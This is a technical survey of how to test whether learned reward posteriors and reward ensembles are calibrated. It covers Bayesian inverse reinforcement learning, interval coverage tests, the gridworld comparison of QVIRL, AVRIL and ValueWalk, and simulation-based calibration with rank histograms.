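# Testing the Calibration of Learned Reward Posteriors and Reward Ensembles

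## Reward posteriors, reward ensembles and the meaning of calibration

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from their behaviour or preferences. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or output. A second algorithm then searches for behaviour with a high total reward. Engineers use reward learning when nobody can write a good reward function by hand. For example, they have used it to train game-playing agents from ranked attempts at a game, and language models from pairs of answers that people compared.

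The evidence used to learn a reward function rarely singles out one candidate, so some methods return a spread of them. The spread can be a probability distribution over reward functions (a reward posterior) or several separately trained models (a reward ensemble). Researchers treat its width as a measure of uncertainty about the reward. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes two main uses of this measure with language models. One is to penalise or discard answers with uncertain scores, so that training does not exploit errors in the reward model. The other is to choose which pairs of answers to send to human annotators. Both uses depend on the spread having roughly the right width, which calibration tests check.

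### From behaviour to a distribution over rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward R for each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value (or expected return) is the average discounted total reward an agent collects by following it. Below, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward.

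Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's actions and looks for R. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the actions seldom contain enough information for one answer. In their four-state example, the expert's preferred action in one state leads at random to any of three states, and a high reward at any one of the three would explain the expert's behaviour. So they kept every candidate and weighted each by Bayes' rule:

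P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

Here D is the set of demonstrations. The prior P(R) represents what the learner assumes about rewards before seeing D. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior when nothing is known about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have almost no reward, and a Beta prior, with peaks at both extremes, for tasks with a few goal states. The likelihood P(D | R) is a model of the demonstrator that gives the probability of the demonstrated actions if R were the true reward.

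Two likelihoods dominate the literature. For demonstrations, most work assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks better actions more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses well. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 88% at β = 2, and more than 99% at β = 5. A high β also makes every observed action stronger evidence, so the assumed β directly affects how narrow the posterior becomes.

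For comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring item A to item B is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

A and B can be two whole trajectories or two answers to the same prompt. For trajectories, R(A) is the total reward along A. Work on language models usually omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

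The Boltzmann formula requires Q for every candidate reward, so the learner must solve a planning problem each time it considers a new one. The Bradley-Terry formula requires only sums of rewards, which makes it much faster to compute. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used it to draw 100,000 posterior samples for an Atari game from 66 preference labels in about five minutes on a laptop. A single sample using the Boltzmann formula would have taken more than ten hours of reinforcement learning. Part of the speed came from freezing all but the last layer of the reward network, so their posterior describes uncertainty about the weights on a fixed set of learned features but not about the features themselves.

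### Approximate posteriors and ensembles

The posterior has an exact formula only in a few special cases. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) approximates it with a random walk through the space of rewards that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, the sampler proposes a neighbouring reward, accepts or rejects it by comparing its posterior density with that of the current reward, and updates the optimal policy only when the new reward has changed it. The samples approach the true posterior given enough steps, but the number of steps needed grows quickly with the number of unknowns.

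Variational inference takes a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters until the distribution is as close to the posterior as the family allows. It is much faster than sampling, but running it longer does not remove the error caused by the choice of family. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this error can arise. An earlier variational method, AVRIL, learns a distribution over rewards but ties it to a single estimate of Q, and hence to a single policy. This leaves out uncertainty about the optimal policy, so the reward intervals are too narrow.

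An ensemble estimates uncertainty without Bayes' rule. The designer trains K reward models that differ in random seed, and sometimes in data sample or output head, then uses the mean of their scores as the reward estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* calls this the predominant approach for language models. The designer also chooses how many standard deviations the interval extends on either side of the mean.

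The members of a reward ensemble may behave like posterior samples, but nothing in the training forces the share of members that favour an answer to equal the probability that the answer is better. Members that start from the same pretrained network and are trained on the same labels can also agree because they share a mistake. Bayesian theory therefore does not guarantee that an ensemble's spread is about right, and only experiments can show whether it is.

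### Calibration and the average-coverage result

A posterior is usually called calibrated if its intervals have appropriate coverage, so that 80% intervals contain the true parameter 80% of the time (*Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical software Stan). A credible interval is an interval to which the posterior assigns a stated probability, called its nominal level. Its coverage is the share of repeated trials in which it contains the true parameter.

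Calibration depends on what counts as a repeated trial. Suppose an experimenter draws a reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations from the likelihood, computes the exact posterior, and records whether the 90% interval for a quantity such as one state's reward or a policy's return contains the true value. In the long run, exactly 90% of these intervals contain the true value.

The reason is short. Drawing R from the prior and then D from the likelihood produces pairs with joint probability P(R) × P(D | R). By Bayes' rule that product equals P(D) × P(R | D), so the experimenter could have produced the same pairs by drawing the data first and the reward second, from the posterior. For any given data set, then, the true reward is just one more draw from the posterior, and by construction 90% of such draws land inside the interval. Averaging over data sets leaves the figure at 90%. In symbols,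 if C(R) is the coverage when the true reward is R,

∫ C(R) P(R) dR = 0.90

*Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters*, a physics paper, proves this as the "Average Coverage Theorem". Rank tests, which are based on the true value's rank among the posterior draws, use the same fact.

The argument holds even if the data set is small or doesn't determine the reward. If the demonstrations carry no information about the reward, the posterior equals the prior, and its 90% intervals still cover the true value 90% of the time but are too wide to be useful. Calibration alone therefore doesn't show that a posterior is useful, so testers also look at sharpness, meaning how narrow the intervals are.

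The guarantee holds on average over the prior, and it can fail badly for a particular reward. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use a model simple enough to check by hand. An unknown μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner sees one measurement y, equal to μ plus noise with standard deviation 1. One can think of μ as the reward of a state and y as a noisy rating of it. The exact posterior is normal with mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71, so the 90% interval is y/2 ± 1.16.

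If μ is fixed and only the measurement is repeated, the interval covers the truth 98% of the time at μ = 0, 91% at μ = 1, 63% at μ = 2 and 25% at μ = 3. Coverage falls because the prior pulls every estimate halfway towards zero, which raises coverage when μ is near zero and lowers it when μ is farther away. Averaged over values of μ drawn from the prior, coverage is exactly 90%.

A reward-learning benchmark with one hand-designed reward therefore measures C(R) at a single point, however many sets of demonstrations the experimenter simulates from that reward. Coverage at that point can be 63% for a correct algorithm or 98% for a faulty one. A person teaching a robot also has one reward, and the theorem guarantees coverage only on average over a population of teachers whose rewards follow the prior, not for her in particular.

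A single run is even weaker evidence, because a faulty program can look better than a correct one. Talts and colleagues give an example in which μ = 0 and the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior is centred at 1.05, about one and a half standard deviations from the truth. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 instead of 1 gives a posterior with the same centre but a standard deviation of 2.24, so the truth is less than half a standard deviation away.

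The result also fails if the prior or the likelihood is wrong. In the same example, suppose the true values of μ have a standard deviation of 2 but the learner assumes 1. The 90% intervals then cover μ 70% of the time, averaged over the real distribution of μ. Coverage is also 70% if the real noise is double what the learner assumes. If the learner instead overestimates the spread of μ or the noise, the intervals are too wide. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, *Bayesian calibration*, call the process that really generates truths and data "nature". The theorem applies when the learner's model matches nature, but nobody knows what that process is for a human demonstrator.

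### Three separate questions

Poor coverage can have more than one cause, and an experiment that finds good coverage can still miss a different fault, so it helps to consider three questions separately.

An experimenter can check entirely in simulation whether the algorithm computed the posterior that its designers specified. If the true rewards are drawn from the prior and the data from the likelihood, the average-coverage result implies that coverage should match its nominal level, so any lasting departure is an error of computation or implementation. Human data are unnecessary and would not help. Talts and colleagues state explicitly that passing such a test does not show that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

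A reward posterior can be wrong because the model doesn't fit the demonstrator. People may not be Boltzmann-rational, and if the likelihood wrongly assumes they are, even a perfect sampler will draw from the wrong posterior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to applied Bayesian statistics, points out that a model that fails on data simulated from itself can't be expected to work on real data, but that passing this test doesn't guarantee it will. A real person's true reward can't be observed, so checks of fit have to use observable data, for example by comparing held-out actions with actions simulated from the posterior. A model can pass these checks and still have the reward wrong, because very different parameter values may predict similar behaviour.

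One test of calibration is whether decisions based on the posterior turn out as predicted. The usual measure is policy loss, the best policy's return minus the chosen policy's return under the same reward. Brown and colleagues use demonstrations to find a lower bound that a given policy's performance under the true reward exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. They evaluate the policy under every sampled reward and take the δ-quantile of the results. If the prior, likelihood and computation are all correct, such bounds hold, on average, with at least the stated probability, even for a policy chosen using the posterior. If any of the three is wrong, choosing a policy this way makes the error worse, because searching for the highest predicted return favours policies whose return the posterior overestimates. Bounds on policy loss have the same problem.

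Good decisions are weak evidence of calibration. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to identical behaviour, even if one is ten times too narrow. Low policy loss in an experiment shows that the posterior mean yields a good policy, but it doesn't test the posterior's width.

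Their own experiments show how the questions get mixed up. They generated random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the rewards from Gaussian distributions, but ran inference with a uniform prior. Neither of their simulated experts was Boltzmann-rational. One was a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other maximised reward over a fixed number of steps, slightly fewer than the full horizon. The method beat an earlier algorithm on both reward error and policy loss, which is good evidence of robustness. To check the accuracy of the posterior itself, they used scatter plots for two states of one 16-state problem, where the sampled rewards lay close to the set of rewards that would have produced the same trajectory. This is a sensible visual check, but it doesn't measure coverage, and no coverage level would have followed from the theorem because both the prior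 and the model of the demonstrator were wrong.

### Fixing the scale and the offset

Before anyone can count how often an interval contains the true reward, the two must be in the same units, and the data often leave the units open. Under the Bradley-Terry model only differences matter, so adding 10 to the score of both answers changes no predicted preference. The same holds for Boltzmann-rational actions in a task that never ends: a constant c added to every state's reward raises every Q by c/(1 − γ) and cancels. (It does not cancel when trajectories have different lengths, because the longer one collects the constant more often.)

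The data also can't determine the scale of the rewards unless β is known, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves both likelihoods unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that when β is known, the rate of mistakes gives information about scale, since it depends on how far apart two options are. The paper also shows that quite different reward functions, not just rescaled ones, can produce exactly the same behaviour, in which case no number of demonstrations can tell them apart.

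The effect of an unfixed offset is most visible in ensembles. Suppose one member scores two answers 3 and 1 and another scores them 13 and 11. Both predict that the first answer is preferred with 88% probability. Yet the standard deviation of each answer's score is about 7, which would suggest great uncertainty if taken as a measure of it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that the offset can differ between prompts as well as between models, which makes the minimum or median across members meaningless. They add a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. *RewardUQ* adopts the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

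The common remedy for posteriors is to normalise. Brown and colleagues restrict the reward weights to unit length. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) centres each reward function and divides it by its norm before measuring the distance between them. In a coverage test, the experimenter has to apply the same transformation to the true reward and every posterior sample before forming the interval, because rescaling the interval's end points afterwards gives a different answer. Normalising in that order preserves the average-coverage result, which holds for any quantity computed from the reward. However, a test on unit-length rewards cannot detect errors about how strongly the person cares.

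## Coverage tests against a known reward

To measure coverage, an experimenter needs a ground-truth reward to compare the intervals with, so these tests take place in simulation. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a ground-truth reward from the prior, which gives one number for each state of the simulated world.
2. Simulate a demonstrator who acts on this reward, usually a Boltzmann-rational one with a chosen β.
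3. Give the learner the demonstrations but not the reward, and compute the reward posterior.
4. For each state, take the 5% and 95% quantiles of the posterior samples as a 90% credible interval. Count a hit if the true reward lies between them.
5. Repeat with a new reward and new demonstrations, then divide the number of hits by the number of intervals.

If the learner's prior and likelihood match steps 1 and 2, correct inference gives 90% coverage in the long run. Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, describe a procedure of this kind for approximate Bayesian methods in general. They use it only to measure how far an approximation distorts coverage. They simulate data from the model the user would ideally fit, then compute the intervals with an approximation that is practical to run.

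Testers often repeat step 4 at many nominal levels and plot the measured coverage against the nominal level. A single level is a weak check because a posterior with the wrong shape can have the right coverage at 90% but not at 50%. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023), for example, uses 19 levels between 5% and 95%.

### Counting worlds, not states

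If the true coverage is c and the experimenter counts n independent intervals, the standard error of the estimate is

√(c(1 − c)/n)

With one interval from each of 100 worlds and nominal coverage c = 0.9, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop to 60% but not to 88%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 worlds.

A world with 64 states yields 64 intervals per run, but these aren't independent, because they all come from the same demonstrations and planning links the states. If the demonstrator heads towards two neighbouring states, at least one of them is probably valuable, and a learner that credits the wrong one will misjudge both. If hits within a world have correlation ρ, the variance of the coverage estimate is 1 + 63ρ times what it would be for independent states. For 100 worlds and 90% coverage, the standard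 error is 0.4 points when ρ = 0 and 1.0 points when ρ = 0.1. The experimenter can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by computing the share of hits in each world and using how much that share varies between worlds.

### Single states and whole reward functions

Per-state intervals don't show how rewards vary together. Suppose two states' rewards have posterior standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a faulty method reports the right distribution for each state but treats the rewards as independent. Both 90% intervals have correct coverage. However, a policy that visits both states collects the sum of the rewards, whose standard deviation is 1.90, while the method reports 1.41. Its 90% interval for the sum therefore covers the truth only 78% of the time. With a correlation of −0.8, the same mistake makes the interval far too wide, with almost 100% coverage.

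To test coverage of the whole reward function, the experimenter needs a joint region that contains 90% of the posterior probability. Separate 90% intervals for each state are not enough. If each interval contained its state's true reward independently of the others, all 64 intervals in a world would do so together in only about one run in a thousand.

Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, build such regions for a closely related problem, inferring the costs behind someone's decisions when each decision solves a one-off optimisation problem. They compute the mean and covariance of the posterior samples, then measure each sample's distance from the mean, adjusted for the covariance. The region extends to the distance that encloses 95% of the samples, and the true cost vector counts as a hit if it falls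 inside. Only the direction of the cost vector affects decisions, so they give every vector unit length and measure distance as an angle.

### Reading a low figure

Suppose the correct posterior for a state's reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a faulty method reports the correct mean but a standard deviation of σ/2. The correct 90% interval is the mean ± 1.64σ, and the reported one is the mean ± 0.82σ. The true reward behaves like a draw from the correct posterior, so it falls inside the reported interval 59% of the time. The method's 50% intervals have 26% coverage, and its 99% intervals have 80% coverage. If the method instead reports 2σ, its 90% intervals have 99.9% coverage.

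Low coverage doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. A 90% interval of the right width whose centre is off by σ has 74% coverage. So does one with the right centre and about two thirds of the right width. Errors can also cancel in the average. Coverage of 80% in half the states and 100% in the other half averages 90%.

### Why coverage needs a second measure

A program that ignores the demonstrations and returns the prior passes a coverage test, because the true rewards are also drawn from the prior. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* that the prior also passes when the test uses joint regions made of the most probable parameter values.

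Lee and colleagues show what such a program gets wrong, using the normal example from the previous section, in which the learner infers μ from one noisy measurement y. The correct posterior is centred at y/2, but a program that returns the prior gives the interval 0 ± 1.64 for every y. By Lee and colleagues' formula, this interval contains μ 98% of the time when y = 0, 82% when y = 2 and 31% when y = 4. Averaged over all possible measurements, its coverage is exactly 90%.

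They therefore estimate coverage for data sets like the one actually observed. One method records a hit or a miss for each simulated data set, then uses logistic regression to predict hits from a few summaries of the data. In an image-analysis example, a nominal 95% interval had about 80% coverage for the image at hand. A tester of reward posteriors could do something similar, using the number of visits to a state as a summary. However, their regression gave no sensible estimates on a larger problem with high-dimensional data.

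Lemos and colleagues instead pick a reference point, grow a ball around it until the ball holds 90% of the posterior samples, and check whether the true parameter is inside. They prove that, under mild conditions, only the correct posterior has the right coverage for every way of choosing the reference point from the data. The points must depend on the data, because otherwise a method that just returns the prior would also pass. A tester can try only a limited number of points and simulations, so passing does not strictly guarantee an accurate posterior, as *Coverage is not enough* (2026) points out.

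The simpler remedy is to report sharpness alongside coverage, because two posteriors with the same coverage can differ in how concentrated they are. In one of Chan and colleagues' settings, 95% regions had 95% coverage with both 50 and 1,000 observed decisions, but the typical angle between a posterior sample and the posterior mean fell from 43 degrees with 50 decisions to 3 degrees with 1,000.

Another option is the log density of the true reward, log p(R | D), which combines calibration and sharpness in one number. For a Gaussian posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, and a true reward r, it is

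−log(s√(2π)) − (r − m)²/(2s²)

The first term grows as the posterior narrows, while the second falls steeply when the truth lies many standard deviations from the centre. The correct posterior has the highest average score, so a method that just returns the prior scores lower on average whenever the demonstrations are informative. In the Gaussian example above, halving the standard deviation lowers the average score by 0.81 and doubling it lowers the score by 0.32, so overconfidence is penalised more than excess caution.

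### The gridworld test of QVIRL, AVRIL and ValueWalk

The clearest published coverage test of reward posteriors comes from Bajgar and colleagues, who compared three methods on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds. The agent can stay put or move in four directions, and 10% of the time a random action replaces the one it chose. The researchers drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. For each world, they simulated five demonstrations of five steps from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 2, so the learner saw at most 25 of the 64 states.

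ValueWalk is an MCMC sampler, and its 5,000 samples per world served as the reference for the true posterior. The other two methods, QVIRL and AVRIL, are variational. The paper proposes QVIRL, while AVRIL is an earlier method that ties the reward to a single estimate of Q.

All three had the correct β, the true dynamics and the normal distribution of rewards as their prior, so the test mostly isolates computational errors. The match was slightly imperfect because Bajgar and colleagues drew the rewards and then made the top 10% of states terminal, meaning that an episode ends there. The positions of the terminal states therefore carry information about the rewards that the prior leaves out.

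| Method | Share of true rewards inside 90% intervals | Log density of the true reward | Share of expert action probabilities inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.888 ± 0.004 | −2.432 ± 0.013 | 0.910 ± 0.003 |
| QVIRL | 0.901 ± 0.004 | −2.437 ± 0.009 | 0.913 ± 0.003 |
| AVRIL | 0.521 ± 0.006 | −7.568 ± 0.284 | 0.727 ± 0.005 |

The ± figures are standard errors across the 100 worlds. For coverage of the true rewards, they are close to the errors that 6,400 independent states would give, so hits within a world were at most weakly correlated.

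QVIRL's coverage is correct to within the precision of the test. ValueWalk's coverage is three standard errors below 90%, which could come from the terminal states or from imperfect sampling. This doesn't make QVIRL the more accurate method, because the two methods' log densities are indistinguishable and QVIRL's posterior still differed measurably from ValueWalk's.

AVRIL is badly overconfident. If its posteriors were Gaussian and correctly centred, coverage of 0.521 would mean they were 43% as wide as they should be. But if the posteriors were too narrow by that factor in every state, the log density would fall by only about 1.4, and AVRIL's is 5.1 below the others. Its widths must therefore be much further off in some states than in others, or its centres must also be wrong. The posterior plots show that the centres are biased towards the prior.

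The log densities also show that the demonstrations provided little information about the reward. The prior alone would score about −2.52 per state, and even ValueWalk improved on that by only 0.09. Returning the prior unchanged would have given 90% coverage and a log density not far below QVIRL's, easily beating AVRIL on both measures. QVIRL did learn from the demonstrations, since its log density is several standard errors above the prior's, but more data would help this test separate good methods.

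The last column of the table gives results for a similar test of behaviour. Each posterior implies a range of probabilities for each action, and the test checks whether the demonstrator's true probability of taking that action falls inside the 90% interval. AVRIL does better on this test than on the reward test, partly because quite different rewards can imply similar action probabilities.

### Why AVRIL's intervals are too narrow

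The three methods differ mainly in how they handle the link between rewards and action values. The Bellman equation states this link:

R(s) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation E averages over the possible next states. Computing R from Q takes one step and avoids the planning problem that must be solved to compute Q from R. ValueWalk and QVIRL therefore do inference mainly on the Q-values and then compute the rewards from them.

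ValueWalk draws samples of the values and converts each sample to a reward function. QVIRL fits a joint Gaussian to the values, including their correlations, and derives a Gaussian for the rewards. Because the largest of several Gaussian values is not Gaussian, QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian of similar mean and variance. This approximation makes QVIRL much faster than sampling, but it misses any skew in the true posterior.

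AVRIL trains two neural networks. One outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, and the other outputs a single estimate of Q. A penalty with weight λ pushes the two networks to satisfy the Bellman equation. But for a fixed Q, the equation allows only one reward for each state, so the penalty narrows the reward distribution towards a single value.

The correct calculation carries the uncertainty about Q over to the reward. Writing V′ for the value of the next state, and assuming that the action always leads to the same one,

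Var(R) = Var(Q) + γ² Var(V′) − 2γ Cov(Q, V′)

Suppose Q and V′ each have a standard deviation of 2, their correlation is 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The reward then has a standard deviation of 1.9. With a single estimate of Q, every term on the right is zero. The spread in AVRIL's posterior then comes only from the prior and the softness of the penalty, and neither measures how much the demonstrations revealed about the reward.

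The width therefore depends heavily on λ. Bajgar and colleagues show this in a 3×3 gridworld with large rewards. At λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the sampled posterior had values between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight states, and at λ = 0.1 the posterior was essentially the prior.

The ValueWalk paper gives AVRIL, a rival method, some help by adapting it to use the known dynamics. For the 8×8 worlds, it also chooses the λ that brings AVRIL closest to ValueWalk's posterior on ten held-out worlds. Ordinary users have no such reference to tune against, so the results probably overstate how well AVRIL would perform for them.

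### Effects on risk-averse policies and active queries

Bajgar and colleagues also used each posterior to choose two policies, one that maximised expected return and a risk-averse one that maximised conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst 10% of cases. They scaled returns in each world so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

| Policy | Return under the true reward | Expected return under ValueWalk's posterior | Average of the worst 10% under ValueWalk's posterior |
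|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, expected return | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, risk-averse | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, expected return | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, risk-averse | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, expected return | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, risk-averse | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

AVRIL's first policy did worse than acting at random because AVRIL's posterior means were badly placed. Narrow intervals can't explain the failure, since the policy with the highest expected return depends only on the posterior mean. Risk aversion helped AVRIL, but the resulting policy was still far behind the others.

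QVIRL's results suggest that good coverage of 90% intervals is not enough to show that a posterior will support risk-averse decisions. Its risk-averse policy improved the worst cases by only 0.7, well within the standard error, and lowered expected return by 17 points. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in its tails than around its mean. Errors in the correlations between states could also explain the result, since a policy's return adds up many rewards. Per-state 90% intervals can have good coverage despite either problem.

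The posterior's width matters more directly when the learner chooses which demonstrations to request. In the active-learning test, the learner started with one demonstration and could request up to 30 more, each time picking the starting state from which it expected to learn most about the reward. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 requests. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty estimates that barely respond to new data, so the learner keeps failing to find informative demonstrations to request.

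QVIRL's queries also outperformed random queries in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task with continuous states. No sampler can supply a reference posterior there. The researchers judged QVIRL by its returns and its predictions of held-out actions, so the evidence on coverage comes only from the small gridworlds.

### Other coverage results

Few other studies have measured the coverage of reward posteriors. The closest results come from neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues tested 40 combinations of problem type, noise and number of decisions, repeating each 100 times. Coverage of their joint 95% regions ranged from 93% to 99%, which is what one would expect from correct regions, given a standard error of about 2 points. Their method also inferred the amount of noise in the decisions, which plays a role similar to β. But as in the gridworld test, the method was given the correct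 model of how the decisions arose.

Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets*, trained a neural network to infer 24 costs of power generators from a simulated day's production schedule. They checked the coverage of joint regions on 4,096 simulated cases and found it slightly below nominal at most levels. The posteriors for running costs were narrow, but those for start-up costs stayed close to the prior because the schedules contain little information about them. A posterior that resembles the prior is correct in this case, so a tester has to check whether the data contained more information before treating the resemblance as a fault.

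Some studies report coverage for confidence intervals, which should contain the true value at the stated rate for any fixed reward, not just on average over a prior. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fixes one set of true parameters and simulates 2,000 sets of feedback. Its 95% intervals have close to 95% coverage and get narrower with more data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) tests intervals for the value of a policy. With 10,000 observations and 300 repetitions, its 95% intervals have 97.0% coverage for a fixed policy and 94.3% for a policy that had to be estimated. These are good results for reward learning, but neither study tests a posterior.

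Work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning more often measures how tightly the posterior concentrates around the true reward. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated the likelihood from earlier tasks with known rewards. They used kernel density estimation, which smooths observed data into a probability density. In a 2×2 gridworld, they plotted the posterior for each state and described a perfect posterior as one that peaks at the true reward. In a simulated sepsis-treatment task, they measured policy loss and took lower values as a sign of concentration.

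Both measures favour a posterior that is too narrow, if its centre is about right. With limited data, a correct posterior should often peak away from the true reward, and its 90% interval should miss the true reward one time in ten. Mandyam and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, their posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour as well as the true one does. The theorem doesn't establish whether the posterior's width is right for the amount of data a user has.

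Gaussian processes, which define a probability distribution over functions, are another common way to represent uncertainty about a reward. *UBP2* (2026), a preference-learning method, uses one to decide where to explore. Its theory requires the model to be "well-calibrated", meaning that the posterior standard deviations give valid error bounds around the true function. The paper derives this property from assumptions about the true reward and dynamics instead of counting how often the bounds contain the true value. This property is also weaker than correct coverage, since bounds that are much too wide still satisfy it.

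## Simulation-based calibration of reward inference

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) records where the true reward falls among the posterior samples, whereas a coverage test records only whether each interval contains it. SBC therefore tests the shape of the posterior as well as its width. In a test on 2,000 simulated Ebola epidemics, *Generative Modeling* (2025) found that SBC exposed errors in three parameters' posteriors that interval coverage had missed.

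### The algorithm

Cook, Gelman and Rubin proposed an early version in 2006, and Talts and colleagues developed it into SBC. Applied to reward inference, it has four steps:

1. As in a coverage test, draw a true reward R* from the prior and simulate demonstrations D.
2. Run the learner on D and collect L independent posterior samples, R_1 to R_L.
3. Pick a quantity f, such as the reward of one state, and count the samples in which it is lower than under the true reward.
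4. Repeat for N worlds and plot a histogram of the counts.

The count in step 3 is the rank of the true value:

r = Σ_l 1[f(R_l) < f(R*)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so r lies between 0 and L.

If inference is exact, each of the L + 1 possible ranks has probability 1/(L + 1). As with the average-coverage result, this is because, for any given D, the true reward is one more draw from the posterior. The true reward and the L posterior samples are therefore L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so the true reward is equally likely to have any rank. This holds for any f and any number of demonstrations.

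The 2006 version converted the share of samples below the true value to a z-score. With a finite number of samples, that share is sometimes exactly 0 or 1, which makes the z-score infinite. Counting ranks avoids this problem. When Talts and colleagues tried the 2006 version on a linear regression that Stan is known to fit very accurately, the histogram wrongly suggested serious faults.

### Reading the histogram

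Suppose an experimenter simulates 1,000 worlds and keeps 9 posterior samples from each. There are 10 possible ranks, so if the learner is correct, each rank should occur in about 100 worlds. Each count is binomial, with standard deviation √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5. Talts and colleagues recommend drawing a band that holds 99% of the expected variation, which here runs from about 76 to 125. Even a correct learner will have at least one of the ten counts outside the band in about one test in ten.

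The shape of the histogram indicates what is wrong. For Gaussian posteriors, the expected counts are:

| Posterior reported by the learner | Rank 0 | Ranks 4 and 5 together | Rank 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Half the correct standard deviation | 239 | 107 | 239 |
| Twice the correct standard deviation | 23 | 327 | 23 |
| Centre too high by half a standard deviation | 199 | 180 | 43 |

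If the posterior is too narrow, the true value often falls above or below all nine samples, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the true value tends to fall near the middle of the samples, and the histogram has a central hump. If the posterior is centered too high, most samples are above the true value, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes downward. Real faults often combine these patterns.

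Errors this large would show up with only 100 worlds, but smaller ones are harder to detect. A posterior that is 10% too narrow gives about 119 worlds at each end, only two standard deviations above the expected count. A plot of the cumulative share of ranks is more sensitive because it adds up small deviations in neighbouring bars. When Talts and colleagues tested an approximate method on a model of HIV prevalence, every bar of the histogram was inside the band, but the cumulative plot showed a slight excess of low ranks.

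A non-uniform histogram doesn't show which part of the program is at fault. In another of their examples, the true values came from a prior with standard deviation 10, while the learner assumed 1. The histogram was U-shaped even though the computation was exact for the prior the learner had been given. In reward learning, SBC can detect a mismatch between the simulator and the learner in β, the discount factor or the rules for terminal states, but the experimenter has to find the cause.

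### Choosing what to rank

The simplest quantity to rank is the reward of a single state. Using one state per world keeps the ranks independent. The experimenter could instead make a separate histogram for each state, but in a world with 64 states, about three histograms would fail a 5% test by chance.

Checking reward differences can reveal faults that are missed by checking each state's reward separately. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) tested a posterior that left out the correlation between two parameters, like the faulty two-state posterior in the previous section. It passed when they ranked either parameter alone but failed when they ranked the sum, difference or product.

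Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, leaves their ranks unchanged. Dividing each reward function by its own norm can change the ranks, because the divisor varies between samples. The normalised reward is therefore a new quantity and needs a separate test.

If the posterior will be used to bound a policy's loss, the experimenter can rank that loss directly. The policy may depend on the demonstrations but not on the samples being ranked. Otherwise the policy has been fitted to those samples and not to the true reward, so the true reward is no longer interchangeable with them. Computing the policy from a separate batch of samples avoids this problem.

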